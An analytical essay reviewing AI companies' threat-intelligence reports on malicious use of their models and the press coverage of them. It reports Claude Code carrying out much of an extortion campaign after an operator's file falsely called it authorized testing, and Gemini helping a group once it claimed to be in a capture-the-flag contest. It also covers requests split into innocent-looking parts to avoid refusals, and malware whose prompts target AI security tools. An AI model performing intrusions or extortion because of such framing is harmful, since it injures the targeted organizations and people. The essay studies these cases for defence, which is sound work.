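# AI companies' threat-intelligence reports on malicious use, and how press and policymakers received them before November 2025

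## How the reports are made, and what OpenAI's series found

AI companies' threat-intelligence reports are public accounts of people whom the companies have caught misusing their models. In computer security, a threat-intelligence report describes who is attacking or abusing systems, how they do it, and what the defenders did about it. Security firms had published such reports for years before OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, brought the practice to AI models in February 2024. Anthropic and Google later published their own. The security industry calls the subjects of these reports "threat actors", meaning people or groups that carry out or attempt attacks, fraud or covert campaigns. They range from state hacking units to romance scammers and marketing firms that sell political comments in bulk.

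Anthropic's August 2025 report described an extortion campaign run with Claude Code, a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs commands by itself). Google's November 2025 report described malware that queries a language model while running. Both came before 13 November 2025, when Anthropic disclosed a largely automated espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002, and attention in the US Congress rose sharply. OpenAI's series is the oldest, and its format has changed little, so readers can follow one company's findings over more than two years.

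### What the company sees, and what it does

A company that runs an AI model has records that outsiders lack: the prompts, the model's answers, and account data such as the sign-up e-mail address, the network a user connects from and the hours of activity. Automated filters called classifiers typically do the first sorting by flagging prompts or outputs that resemble a given kind of misuse. Human investigators then examine the flagged material.

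The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, for example, describes a Russian-speaking developer who was building Windows malware and hiding it in a fake copy of Crosshair-X, a tool for video gamers. The developer signed up with temporary e-mail addresses and abandoned each account after one conversation about one improvement to the code. OpenAI credits its "scaled cyber abuse detection process" with finding the accounts but does not explain how it works. The developer had also pasted error messages and code into ChatGPT, and the investigators used these to learn about the servers controlling the malware.

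Other cases begin with a tip. Meta, the owner of Facebook, supplied the lead for "Uncle Spam", an influence operation (an effort to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it) from China. The operation produced posts on both sides of the American debate over tariffs.

A single prompt rarely shows whether a user is malicious. People translate text, fix scripts and build websites for both fraud and ordinary work, and OpenAI says a "meaningful share" of the threat activity it sees falls in this gray zone. Its investigators therefore look for patterns across accounts and over time. For example, prompts written in Chinese during mainland Chinese business hours are suspicious when the same accounts pose as European journalists.

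Once the investigators have a case, OpenAI bans the accounts. It usually shares technical indicators with industry partners. These are traces, such as file fingerprints or server addresses, that let others detect an attack. In the Crosshair-X case, it also got the code-hosting provider to take down the malicious download. Its safety teams use what they learn to adjust detection and the models' behavior. After these steps, OpenAI publishes a case study, which normally covers the actor, the behavior, the "completions" (what the model produced) and the impact.

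The impact part is usually the weakest, because a model developer sees what a user asked for but often not what happened to the victim. A security firm sees the phishing e-mail or the malware on the victim's machine, but often not the prompts used to produce it. Combining the two kinds of evidence helps, though the link between them can be weak. In October 2025 OpenAI described Korean-language accounts whose activity overlapped with a hacking campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions that the security firm Trellix had documented. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had generated the malware Trellix described, and it would not independently attribute the accounts to North Korea.

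### The series from February 2024 to October 2025

The first report in OpenAI's series, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), was about state hackers. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft thwart "state-affiliated" attackers' malicious use of AI* lists five actors, from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, who had used the models to research companies, translate technical articles, debug code and write phishing content. In the report, OpenAI concluded that the models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious cyber tasks.

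OpenAI next reported on influence operations. In May 2024, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) covered five, all stopped within three months, and found that none appeared to have meaningfully increased its audience by using OpenAI's services. *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) followed in October, during what the company called a year of global elections.

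In February 2025, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) described OpenAI as the first AI research lab to publish reports of this kind. The report added scams to the series, describing a network that approached American men in their forties, often in medical jobs, by replying to their social media posts about golf. It also covered fraudulent job applicants and a user designing a social media monitoring tool, supposedly for Chinese security forces.

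The June 2025 report covered ten cases. Five were influence operations, two were cyber operations and one was a job scam run by text message. Another involved fake applicants for remote IT jobs, whose behavior matched schemes publicly linked to North Korea. The tenth mixed propaganda with attempts to recruit sources, including an offer of $2,000 an hour for interviews on US economic policy. OpenAI thought four of the ten likely came from China.

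OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the October edition, has seven case studies: three on cyber operations, two on influence operations, one on scam networks in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, and one on users apparently linked to Chinese government entities. One of those users asked for help writing a proposal for a system to warn of travel by Uyghurs whom the police considered high-risk. OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024.

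### A hacking case and a propaganda case

Outside evidence supports the October hacking case unusually well. OpenAI called the case "Phish and Scripts" and also published it separately as *Cyber Operation* (2025). OpenAI's investigators identified a cluster of accounts whose users wrote in Chinese. At least one account had a sign-up e-mail address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. The activity overlapped with that of a group the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity already knew, which they track as UNK_DROPPITCH and UTA0388 respectively. OpenAI does not say whether it noticed the prompts or the e-mail address first.

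The users had ChatGPT write phishing e-mails in Chinese, English and Japanese, then asked for small changes such as a regional term or a reference to a particular institution. The e-mails were usually short, polite notes from an invented academic or conference organizer. The users also worked with ChatGPT on code for command and control, the channel through which an intruder sends orders to an infected machine. Parts of that code resembled malware that Volexity calls GOVERSHELL.

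OpenAI's investigators judged the users competent but unsophisticated. The users discussed the details of encryption but protected their traffic with a single fixed key, and they left implausible contact details in their email signatures. They targeted Taiwan's chip industry, American universities and think tanks, and groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party, which fitted what Chinese intelligence would want.

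OpenAI disabled the accounts and shared indicators with partners. It judged that its models had helped the users make fewer language errors and write routine code faster, but had given them no new offensive capability. The users had also looked into automating the whole process with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, so that software would collect targets from the web and write to each one. OpenAI could not tell whether they went ahead.

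OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. Ben Nimmo published the scale through the Brookings Institution in 2020, before he became an author of OpenAI's reports. Category 1 is activity on one platform with no breakout. Category 2 is activity on several platforms, still with little pickup by real communities. In Category 4, the material has reached mainstream media.

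The Russian operation "Stop News", which resembled the work of a marketing company, shows how the scale is used. OpenAI first exposed it in October 2024, and it later returned. In the most elaborate cases, the operators had ChatGPT write a video script in Russian, then cut the script into two-sentence pieces and asked for a video prompt for each, apparently to paste into another company's video generator. They also had the script translated into French. The videos praised Russia's role in Africa. The operation's main X account had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four reposts. The most popular TikTok video reached 63,300 views, but OpenAI found no sign that the media or anyone else had passed the videos on.

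OpenAI placed the operation in Category 2. A year earlier, the company had rated it too high, at Category 3, largely because Stop News seemed to have partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and other researchers had a better view of the websites. They then showed that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had used technical flaws to add material without the site owners' knowledge.

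Another October case suggests that a ban may have little effect on an operation as a whole. After OpenAI banned the accounts behind "Nine—emdash Line", a likely Chinese campaign against the Philippine president and Hong Kong activists, the news site Philstar.com found part of the network still posting on X.

### How far the evidence goes

OpenAI's reports repeatedly find that threat actors add AI to methods they already have and rarely build new methods around it. The October 2025 scam cases illustrate this. One Cambodian group used ChatGPT to translate an entire WhatsApp conversation among fake happy investors, staged for a single target. A scam center in Myanmar used it to assign desks and dormitory places.

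The finding seems right as a description of the published cases, but it covers only the kinds of attack that AI makes possible, not how many attacks there are or how often they succeed. In its cyber cases, OpenAI usually tests whether a model gave the user something unavailable from public sources. A group that can now write passable Japanese without a Japanese speaker does not meet that test, but it may still deceive more people.

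Refusals also limit what OpenAI sees. Its models refused openly malicious requests, so users asked for innocent-looking components and presumably put them together elsewhere. The most harmful steps are therefore the least likely to appear in the company's records.

OpenAI calls its October chapter on Chinese government users a "limited snapshot" drawn from a selection of its bans. It gives no criteria for which cases it publishes, and some of them involve its own interests. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) is a full OpenAI report on two Chinese campaigns, one against American data centers and one against US tariffs and technology policy. The second had links to accounts spreading false claims about a leak of ChatGPT data. Most of the posts drew little or no engagement. OpenAI argued that the campaigns mattered because they revealed Chinese operators'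 intentions. That is reasonable, but OpenAI has data centers to build, and a company that didn't might have chosen a different case.

OpenAI does not publish a rate of misuse, so readers cannot tell whether the more than 40 networks it reported over about twenty months were nearly all the organized misuse of ChatGPT or a tiny part of it. The closest figure is its estimate that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it for scams. OpenAI also estimates that people use it to identify scams millions of times a month. If the two figures count comparable things, scammers use ChatGPT at least several hundred thousand times a month, but OpenAI does not publish that number. Any rate would be hard to define, because the same translation request is misuse from one user and not from another.

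OpenAI can see little of what happens on other models. It could not confirm which video generator Stop News used, or whether the phishing group moved to DeepSeek. Skilled attackers have good reason to avoid a service that logs their prompts, and OpenAI receives no data from models that run on an attacker's own machine. The reports quite possibly over-represent people who are careless.

OpenAI wants its reports to help other companies, governments and the public recognize these operations, which doesn't require a representative sample. There is some evidence that this works. A 2025 Anthropic report allowed OpenAI to connect an influence operation on Anthropic's models to the actor behind "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had stopped the year before. OpenAI also argues that criminals who build AI into every step of their work expose every step to investigators, as the fake IT applicants did. Outsiders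 can check much of the influence material because the posts are public and the reports include screenshots and account details. The hacking cases are harder to check because the October report gives no file fingerprints or server addresses for its three cyber cases, so readers have to rely on OpenAI's account of what the prompts contained.

### Press coverage of the 2025 reports

Journalists did not have the prompts either, so they could mainly relay OpenAI's account, and they dropped some of its hedging. Cybersecurity Help's article on the June report, *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors*, put "cyber ops" in its headline, although only two of the ten cases were cyber operations. It summarized one case as Chinese operatives using ChatGPT for "cyberattack research". OpenAI had written that the users were likely Chinese and that their questions about hacking tools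 were basic, suggesting little expertise.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025) appeared on 7 October, the same day as the next report, and kept closer to the report's text. It stated near the top the main finding that threat actors were adding AI to their existing toolchains rather than starting from scratch. It also called the series monthly, although the previous report was four months old. This small error makes the series sound more like regular statistics than it is.

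### Whether the 2026 reports change the finding

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) repeats the finding that threat actors typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. It also reports that some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI thought this was probably because some of the accounts posting them were more popular than others.

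Two of the February cases fit this pattern slightly less well. A Cambodian romance scam used a chatbot to talk to its Indonesian targets before human scammers took over, which is closer to a process designed around AI. Judging by the scammers' messages, it may have been making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. In the other case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but status reports that the user later asked ChatGPT to edit suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

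The clearest movement is in the reach of influence operations.

| Report | Operation and apparent origin | Breakout Scale | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | High Five, Philippines | 2 | Thousands of comments, most with no response |
| October 2025 | Stop News, Russia | 2 (earlier 3) | Few followers, no wider pickup |
| February 2026 | Trolling Stone, several countries | Low 4 | Articles on Argentine news sites |
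| February 2026 | No Bell, Russia | Low 4 | Articles on African news sites |
| June 2026 | Tech and Tariffs, China | 1 | Little or no engagement |
| August 2026 | Burke Institute campaign, Russia | Low 3 | Some signs of a genuine audience |
| October 2026 | Bogus Bylines, Iran | 4 | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
| October 2026 | Dark Clark, Russia | 5 | Fact-checks, official denials, a politician's response |

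The August entry comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), which covers accounts promoting a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reported the rating. The two October operations come from OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) called them the first high-impact campaigns OpenAI had reported, although two operations had already reached Category 4 in February.

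AI does not obviously explain the rise. The Russian group ran a fake think tank in Latin America whose local employees produced much of its material, apparently without knowing whom they worked for. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports OpenAI's view that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. OpenAI says the Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, in which they sometimes took credit for events they had not caused.

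Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, accepted the description of AI as a shortcut for the Russians but not for the Iranians. He said in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that AI had given the Iranian operators prose authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which such an operation would have struggled with a few years earlier. He seems to be right. Planting articles under false names is an old method, but if AI lets a group succeed at it where it would previously have failed, "existing methods" doesn't fully describe what has changed.

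Neither the February nor the October 2026 report includes a hacking case, so OpenAI's conclusion that its models gave hackers no new capability dates from 2025 and may no longer hold. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers across the internet, published *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold".

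## Anthropic's August 2025 report on extortion with Claude Code

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published on 27 August, describes an extortionist who had the coding agent Claude Code run much of the attack. In about a month, the attacker, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-2002, used it against at least 17 organizations, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. In OpenAI's 2025 hacking cases, by contrast, people asked ChatGPT for text or code and then carried out the attacks themselves.

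The attacker stole data and threatened to publish it, rather than encrypting victims' files as traditional ransomware does. Anthropic puts the demands at $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin in one part of the report, but writes in another that some exceeded $500,000.

### The campaign in five phases

The operator gave Claude Code a file of instructions that applied to every session. The file set out the operator's preferred methods and target priorities, and falsely described the work as authorized security testing. Anthropic says the file was only a guide and that Claude Code still made tactical and strategic decisions.

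In the first phase, reconnaissance, the operator had no particular victims in mind. Claude Code scanned thousands of VPN endpoints, the gateways employees use to connect to an internal network from outside. It identified vulnerable ones and sorted the results by country and technology.

In the second phase, the operator got into the victims' networks. The operator seems to have supplied Claude Code with access to at least some of them. Anthropic's mock-up of a session summary includes the phrase "supplied access details", and Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) states that these intrusions began with compromised VPNs. Once inside, Claude Code located the most important servers and collected login credentials. It also advised the operator in real time on gaining higher privileges and moving between machines.

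In the third phase, the operator used Claude Code to develop malware meant to evade antivirus software. Claude Code altered an existing program for carrying network traffic and wrote a new one, then suggested changes when early versions failed.

In the fourth phase, data theft, Claude Code extracted records from a defense contractor, healthcare providers and a financial institution, among others. The records included social security numbers, bank details, patient information and documents under US arms-export controls. Claude Code also organized the material by how the operator could make money from it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code decided which data to take, so the operator's role in this phase is unclear beyond the general aim of extortion.

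In the last phase, Claude Code analyzed the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand. It drafted "profit plans" that compared blackmailing the organization, selling the data to other criminals and extorting individuals named in it. It also wrote ransom notes that quoted the victim's own figures, threatened trouble with its industry's regulators and set a deadline of 48 to 72 hours. The notes appeared on victims' screens at startup. The operator presumably chose among the plans and handled any payment, but Anthropic does not describe this.

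Anthropic ends its account of each phase with a paragraph on the AI's role but includes none on the human operator's. Readers have to work out what the operator did from the instruction file and a few remarks.

### Three other cases

Anthropic also describes North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at Western technology companies, in breach of sanctions. OpenAI had reported similar applicants in June. Anthropic adds that about 80% of their Claude use was consistent with already having a job, and that 61% of the activity was building the visible parts of websites and apps. Some asked for help with tasks as basic as using an e-mail program. Anthropic concludes that the workers could not have done their jobs without AI, so North Korea no longer needs to train each one for years.

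In another case, a seller in Britain offered ransomware on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic thinks the seller could not have built or debugged the encryption without Claude. The company does not say how many buyers or victims there were.

The third is a nine-month campaign by a Chinese group against Vietnamese targets. The group used Claude for 12 of the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of what attackers do. In the report, Anthropic writes that the group "appears to have compromised" major telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural management systems. In its shorter announcement, Anthropic calls the same case an attempt to compromise telecommunications infrastructure.

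### The claim that one person can do a team's work

Anthropic makes a weaker and a stronger claim about how much AI helps a lone attacker. At the start of the GTG-2002 case study, it writes that such attacks would be "more difficult and time-consuming" for an individual to carry out by hand. By the end, it writes that a single operator can have the impact of "an entire cybercriminal team". The weaker claim is easy to accept, since Claude Code did a lot of work that somebody would otherwise have had to do. There is little evidence about impact to support the stronger one.

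Anthropic names no victims and does not confirm that anyone paid. It describes at least 17 organizations as "potentially" affected and, in the announcement, as "targeted", so the number of successful break-ins is uncertain. It labels all its exhibits from the campaign "simulated". For example, its staff wrote the sample ransom note after studying files from the real operation. Anthropic also does not compare the campaign with attacks made without AI, such as by estimating how many organizations a lone extortionist normally attacks in a month, or how many people an ordinary gang would need to attack 17.

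Anthropic refers to a single cybercriminal, but this is hard to check because the company banned several accounts and does not explain how it knows that one person was behind them. Constantinescu (2025), in *Cybercriminals Exploit Anthropic’s AI in Global Extortion Campaign*, a post for the security firm Bitdefender, called the attacker a gang.

Anthropic has also described Claude's independence in different ways. Jacob Klein, who heads its threat-intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat*. In November, Anthropic wrote that humans had "remained very much in the loop". Both statements can be true if Claude took part in every phase while a person directed it. But by then Anthropic was presenting GTG-1002 as a major escalation, so it had a reason to stress the human role in the earlier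 case.

Klein qualified the claim with "If you're a sophisticated actor", a condition that much of the coverage dropped. The detailed methods in the instruction file suggest that this operator had some experience, so the case best supports the conclusion that a capable criminal can handle more victims at once. Claude Code probably saved the most labor on the slow work of reading each victim's accounts and writing a tailored threat.

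Later cases make the stronger claim more believable. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic tries to assess how much AI adds to an attack's speed, scale and depth. A suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters collected login tokens for more than 40 organizations' systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A lone French-speaking activist broke into a political campaign platform and took about 140,000 records. Anthropic still relies on its own judgment of what these people could have done without AI, but this report documents a single operator's output much better than the August 2025 report did.

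### What Anthropic did about it, and what it withheld

Anthropic's investigators found GTG-2002 by actively looking for it, which the company calls "ad hoc threat hunting". Its automated safeguards had evidently not stopped the campaign. Anthropic banned the accounts, began building a classifier for this type of activity, added a second detection method and passed technical indicators to partners and authorities. Engadget's *Anthropic admits its AI is being used to conduct cybercrime* noted that the company did not explain how the new detection method worked.

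The timing is also slightly unclear. Anthropic said in its announcement that it banned the accounts as soon as it discovered the operation. It later dated the findings to June 2025, but The Hacker News (2025) dated the disruption to July.

Anthropic says it published the cases to help industry, governments and researchers strengthen their defenses, and it promised more reports. That aim can justify some of the omissions, since naming the victims would have harmed them again and real prompts might have helped imitators. But outsiders cannot check the central case as a result. They can check more about the ransomware seller, because Anthropic printed the seller's site address, contact e-mail and forum advertisements, which it could do without exposing a victim.

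### How the press took it

Anthropic's announcement said that the attacker had used AI "to what we believe is an unprecedented degree". BBC's *AI firm says its technology weaponised by hackers* and Semafor's *Hackers use Anthropic’s AI in large-scale cybercrime attempt* (2025) included "we believe" when quoting the phrase. The Hacker News, Engadget and Bloomberg, whose story ran in The Star as *Anthropic says attacker used AI tool in widespread hacks* (2025), kept "unprecedented" but dropped "we believe". Bloomberg and Engadget both listed earlier OpenAI cases but did not use them to check whether the attack was unprecedented. The word was probably accurate for the cases that AI companies had published by then, though nobody could say what attackers had done undetected.

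*Anthropic thwarts hacker attempts to misuse Claude AI for cybercrime* (Sriram, 2025), a Reuters article, played the case down. It said Anthropic had "detected and blocked" hackers, but it did not mention the 17 organizations, so a reader would have thought the attacks failed. It did note that Anthropic had published no technical indicators, which most other coverage omitted.

Geoff White, who co-presents a BBC podcast on North Korean hacking, told the BBC that AI "isn't currently creating entirely new crimewaves" and that many ransomware attacks still began with phishing or known kinds of software flaw. *Vibe hacking puts chatbots to work for cybercriminals*, a story by the news agency AFP that ran in The Standard, quoted Rodrigue Le Bayon of the security company Orange Cyberdefense. He expected AI to increase the number of victims by helping existing attackers get more done, but did not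 foresee a whole new population of hackers.

Vitaly Simonovich of Cato Networks, another security company, disagreed with Le Bayon about beginners. Although he had never developed malware, he had got ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Microsoft's Copilot to produce password-stealing code. Claude and Google's Gemini refused. His result is some evidence that AI can help a novice write malware, but he had ten years' experience in security, and writing a program is only one part of breaking into an organization. None of these experts had seen Anthropic's records, so they were judging the general trend and could not confirm the case.

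Other commentators made stronger claims than Anthropic. Forrester, a research firm that advises companies on security, said in *Vibe Hacking And No-Code Ransomware* that attackers were acting "often without human intervention" and with minimal technical skill. In the Entrepreneur article *‘Agentic AI Has Been Weaponized’*, James (2025) said hackers were automating sophisticated attacks with "little technical knowledge". Both conflated the extortionist, whom Anthropic called sophisticated, with the ransomware seller, whom it did not.

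The consumer group Public Citizen used the case to argue for regulation. *AI-Powered Cybercrime Spree Shows Why Regulation Cannot Wait* described the stolen defense material as "classified". Anthropic had said only that the material was under export control, which also covers a lot of unclassified material.

Several readers considered the report candid. heise online's *Threat report* called it unusually blunt, praised its detailed account of real events, and wondered whether Anthropic's competitors would be as open. OpenAI had already been publishing such cases for 18 months. Constellation Research's *Anthropic* (2025), a note for business technology buyers, said that the company was "winning enterprise credibility with the transparency". The comment was meant as praise, but it also shows that admitting misuse can help a company sell its product.

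The accusation of marketing became public in November, over the GTG-1002 report. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quoted the security researcher Daniel Card, who called it "a marketing stunt". The Stack quoted a consultant who scored it "90% Flex 10% Value" because it gave defenders no indicators. The complaint about indicators applies equally to the August account of GTG-2002. A company can be candid while advertising itself, but published indicators would have made the candor easier to establish.

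### What "vibe hacking" came to mean

"Vibe hacking" plays on "vibe coding", which means making software by telling an AI in ordinary language what to do. Anthropic credits the term to security researchers and applies it to having a coding agent carry out operations on victims' networks. BGR's *Anthropic Says Bad Actors Have Now Turned To 'Vibe Hacking'* explained it similarly. AFP's story used the term for beginners tricking chatbots into producing malicious programs, which fits the ransomware seller better than GTG-2002.

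Two other outlets gave the term an unrelated meaning. Common Dreams defined it as using AI to manipulate human emotions and trust, and Red Hot Cyber as "a highly advanced form of social engineering", the security industry's name for tricking people. They may have been misled by the word "vibe", or by Anthropic's description of the ransom demands as "psychologically targeted". An organization that followed these definitions would train its staff to resist manipulation, even though GTG-2002 got in through remote-access systems.

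The term still has no settled meaning. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of how cybercriminals adopt AI, applies it to fairly skilled people who use AI coding to speed up their work. In September 2026, Anthropic used the term for attackers who give an AI a general goal and leave the details to the AI, often without understanding the victim's systems. This second meaning is closer to the original sense of vibe coding but fits GTG-2002 less well, because that operator supplied detailed methods.

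### How typical the case was

Anthropic chose to publish GTG-2002, a striking case that may also be rare. The best check on this is *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matches what each user did to the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK. Moix and Klein had also worked on the August report.

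Like 80% of the users, GTG-2002 misused Claude Code, but it was unusual in how far into the attack it used the AI. It used Claude to write malware, as did 560 of the 832 accounts (67.3%), and also for lateral movement, which means getting from one machine to others inside a victim's network. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) had used Claude for lateral movement.

The true share of such cases could be lower still. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to analyze, and people who run a whole attack through Claude probably leave more detail than people who ask for one script. Guru and colleagues do not give the total number of bans, and they treat each account as one actor, although an operation like GTG-2002 can use several.

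Cases of this kind seem to be getting more common. Guru and colleagues gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. The share of users at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The score also measures how worrying an account looks, so a user can score highly without having harmed anyone.

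The change in what people asked for is more direct evidence. Searching for user accounts inside a compromised network rose by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6%. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) also reports that the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques, not far below the average of about 20 for the most skilled. This supports Anthropic's August 2025 argument that the complexity of an attack no longer reveals much about the attacker's skill. It doesn't show that the beginners' attacks succeeded, because the study counts what people used Claude for, not how many victims they had.

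## Google's November 2025 report on malware that uses AI while running

On 5 November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) published *Advances in Threat Actor Usage of AI Tools*, which mainly covered malware that queries a language model while running. GTIG also tracks hackers outside Google's own products, so the report could include malware that used another company's model instead of Gemini.

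### How this differs from malware written with AI

When a criminal has a chatbot write a program, the result is an ordinary file. The British ransomware seller in Anthropic's August report needed Claude to build the ransomware, which then ran without it. *Google found real examples of AI-powered malware*, an explainer from the nonprofit CivAI, contrasts this with malware that uses AI as part of how it works internally. Such malware contains a request to a model in place of some of its instructions. When it runs, it sends the request, receives code or commands, and executes them.

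The difference matters for detection because traditional antivirus software compares files with signatures, which are fixed patterns from malware that analysts have already examined. A program that rewrites itself may no longer match its old signature, and a scanner cannot find harmful commands in a file if they arrive only when the program runs.

Neither method hides what the program does, such as copying a user's documents to an unknown server, and many security products watch for that behavior. CivAI also points out that malware authors were disguising code long before language models. A model might produce more varied disguises, but the malware has to contact it, and defenders can notice or block the connection.

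### The five families

GTIG listed five malware families, or groups of closely related samples, and gave each a status label.

| Family | What it does | Role of AI | GTIG's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRUITSHELL | Gives an attacker remote control of a computer | Contains prompts meant to get past AI-based security tools | Observed in operations |
| PROMPTFLUX | Installs itself behind a decoy program | Asks Gemini to rewrite its code | Experimental |
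| PROMPTLOCK | Steals and encrypts files on Windows and Linux | Has a model write the scripts that do this | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Steals documents and system information | Has a Qwen model write the Windows commands | Observed in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Steals login tokens for GitHub and npm, two services for programmers | Uses AI tools on the victim's machine to look for other secrets | Observed in operations |

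FRUITSHELL fits the list poorly because, as GTIG describes it, its prompts are meant to mislead the defender's AI, and the malware does not query a model to do its work.

Researchers at New York University built PROMPTLOCK as a prototype, and the security firm ESET at first mistook it for an active threat, according to *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*, an article from the university's engineering school, NYU Tandon. The researchers' paper, *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), showed that modest open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, could take an attack from searching a computer to writing the ransom note. They tested the prototype under controlled conditions and left out movement between machines and advanced evasion. GTIG's table, which appears under a heading about threat actors, lists PROMPTLOCK as a proof of concept but does not mention the university,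 so a reader could easily take it for a criminal's unfinished work.

QUIETVAULT has the best-documented harm of the five. It spread in August 2025 through a compromised version of nx, a package that programmers use to manage code. Wiz's *Exploitation of s1ngularity exposed cloud keys for lateral movement* describes how the group UNC6426 then used a stolen GitHub token to enter one organization's code repositories and took over its entire cloud environment within about 72 hours. SC Media's *Nx npm supply chain hack weaponized to breach cloud environment* gives the same timeline, citing a later Google report.

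It's less clear how much the AI contributed. Wiz, a cloud security company, writes that the malware used an AI developer tool to find credentials, including GitHub tokens. GTIG writes that the malware itself targeted GitHub tokens and used AI to look for other secrets. If GTIG is right, this break-in might have succeeded without AI.

### PROMPTSTEAL

In June 2025, GTIG found APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, using PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, reported the same malware under the name LAMEHUG. PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware GTIG had seen query a language model in a live operation.

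The program is disguised as an image generator. While the victim works through its menus, it contacts Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, probably using stolen access tokens. There it requests commands from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The commands are meant to record the computer's hardware, running processes and network details, and to copy office files, PDFs and text files from the user's main folders. The program runs the returned commands without checking them, then sends the results to the attackers' server.

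The requests are fixed, so the model does not analyze the victim or select what is worth stealing. APT28's programmers could surely have written these commands themselves. Leaving the commands out of the malware hides them from scanners, but the theft fails if the model is unreachable or gives a wrong answer. GTIG does not say how many computers APT28 infected or what it took. It did find newer samples that were better disguised and communicated with the attackers differently, which suggests the group thought the tool worth developing.

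### PROMPTFLUX

GTIG also found PROMPTFLUX in June. Its "Thinking Robot" module periodically queries Gemini for code that would evade antivirus software and saves the responses in a log. The module requests the latest stable version of a Gemini model, so the malware would keep working after Google retired an older one. PROMPTFLUX also tries to copy itself to USB drives and shared network folders.

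In the main sample GTIG describes, however, the author had switched off the function that would update the malware with Gemini's code and had limited how often the program could call Gemini. Another version was designed to have Gemini rewrite the whole program every hour while keeping the decoy, the access key and the instructions for the next rewrite, so that each version could produce another.

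GTIG concluded that PROMPTFLUX was still in development or testing and could not, in its current state, compromise a victim's device or network. GTIG did not identify who wrote it, but the file names imitated common software, which suggested a financial motive. Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved and used the case to train Gemini to refuse similar requests.

### The "new operational phase"

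In its report's summary, GTIG announced "a new operational phase of AI abuse", in which attackers were deploying AI-enabled malware in active operations. The table partly supports this claim. It lists three families in use and two as experimental, but excluding FRUITSHELL leaves only PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT in use. PROMPTFLUX, the only family designed to rewrite its own code, was not ready. AI-enabled malware had reached real victims, but two programs are weak evidence of a new phase.

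Later in the report, GTIG was more careful, calling some of the techniques experimental and writing that it was "only now starting to see this type of activity". In a short post on the same day, Google (2025) said that adversaries were "experimenting with novel AI-enabled operations", which is closer to what the table shows.

Much of the rest of the report is about people using Gemini for familiar tasks such as phishing, research and coding. Gemini first refused to help a Chinese group, then helped after the group claimed to be in a capture-the-flag contest, a hacking competition. An Iranian group, TEMP.Zagros, posed as students and gave Gemini a script containing an encryption key and the address of the group's control server, which helped Google disrupt its campaign. GTIG repeatedly compares such cases with its January 2025 finding that attackers used Gemini for productivity and gained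 no novel capabilities. OpenAI had reached much the same conclusion about its own users.

### An early warning or weak code

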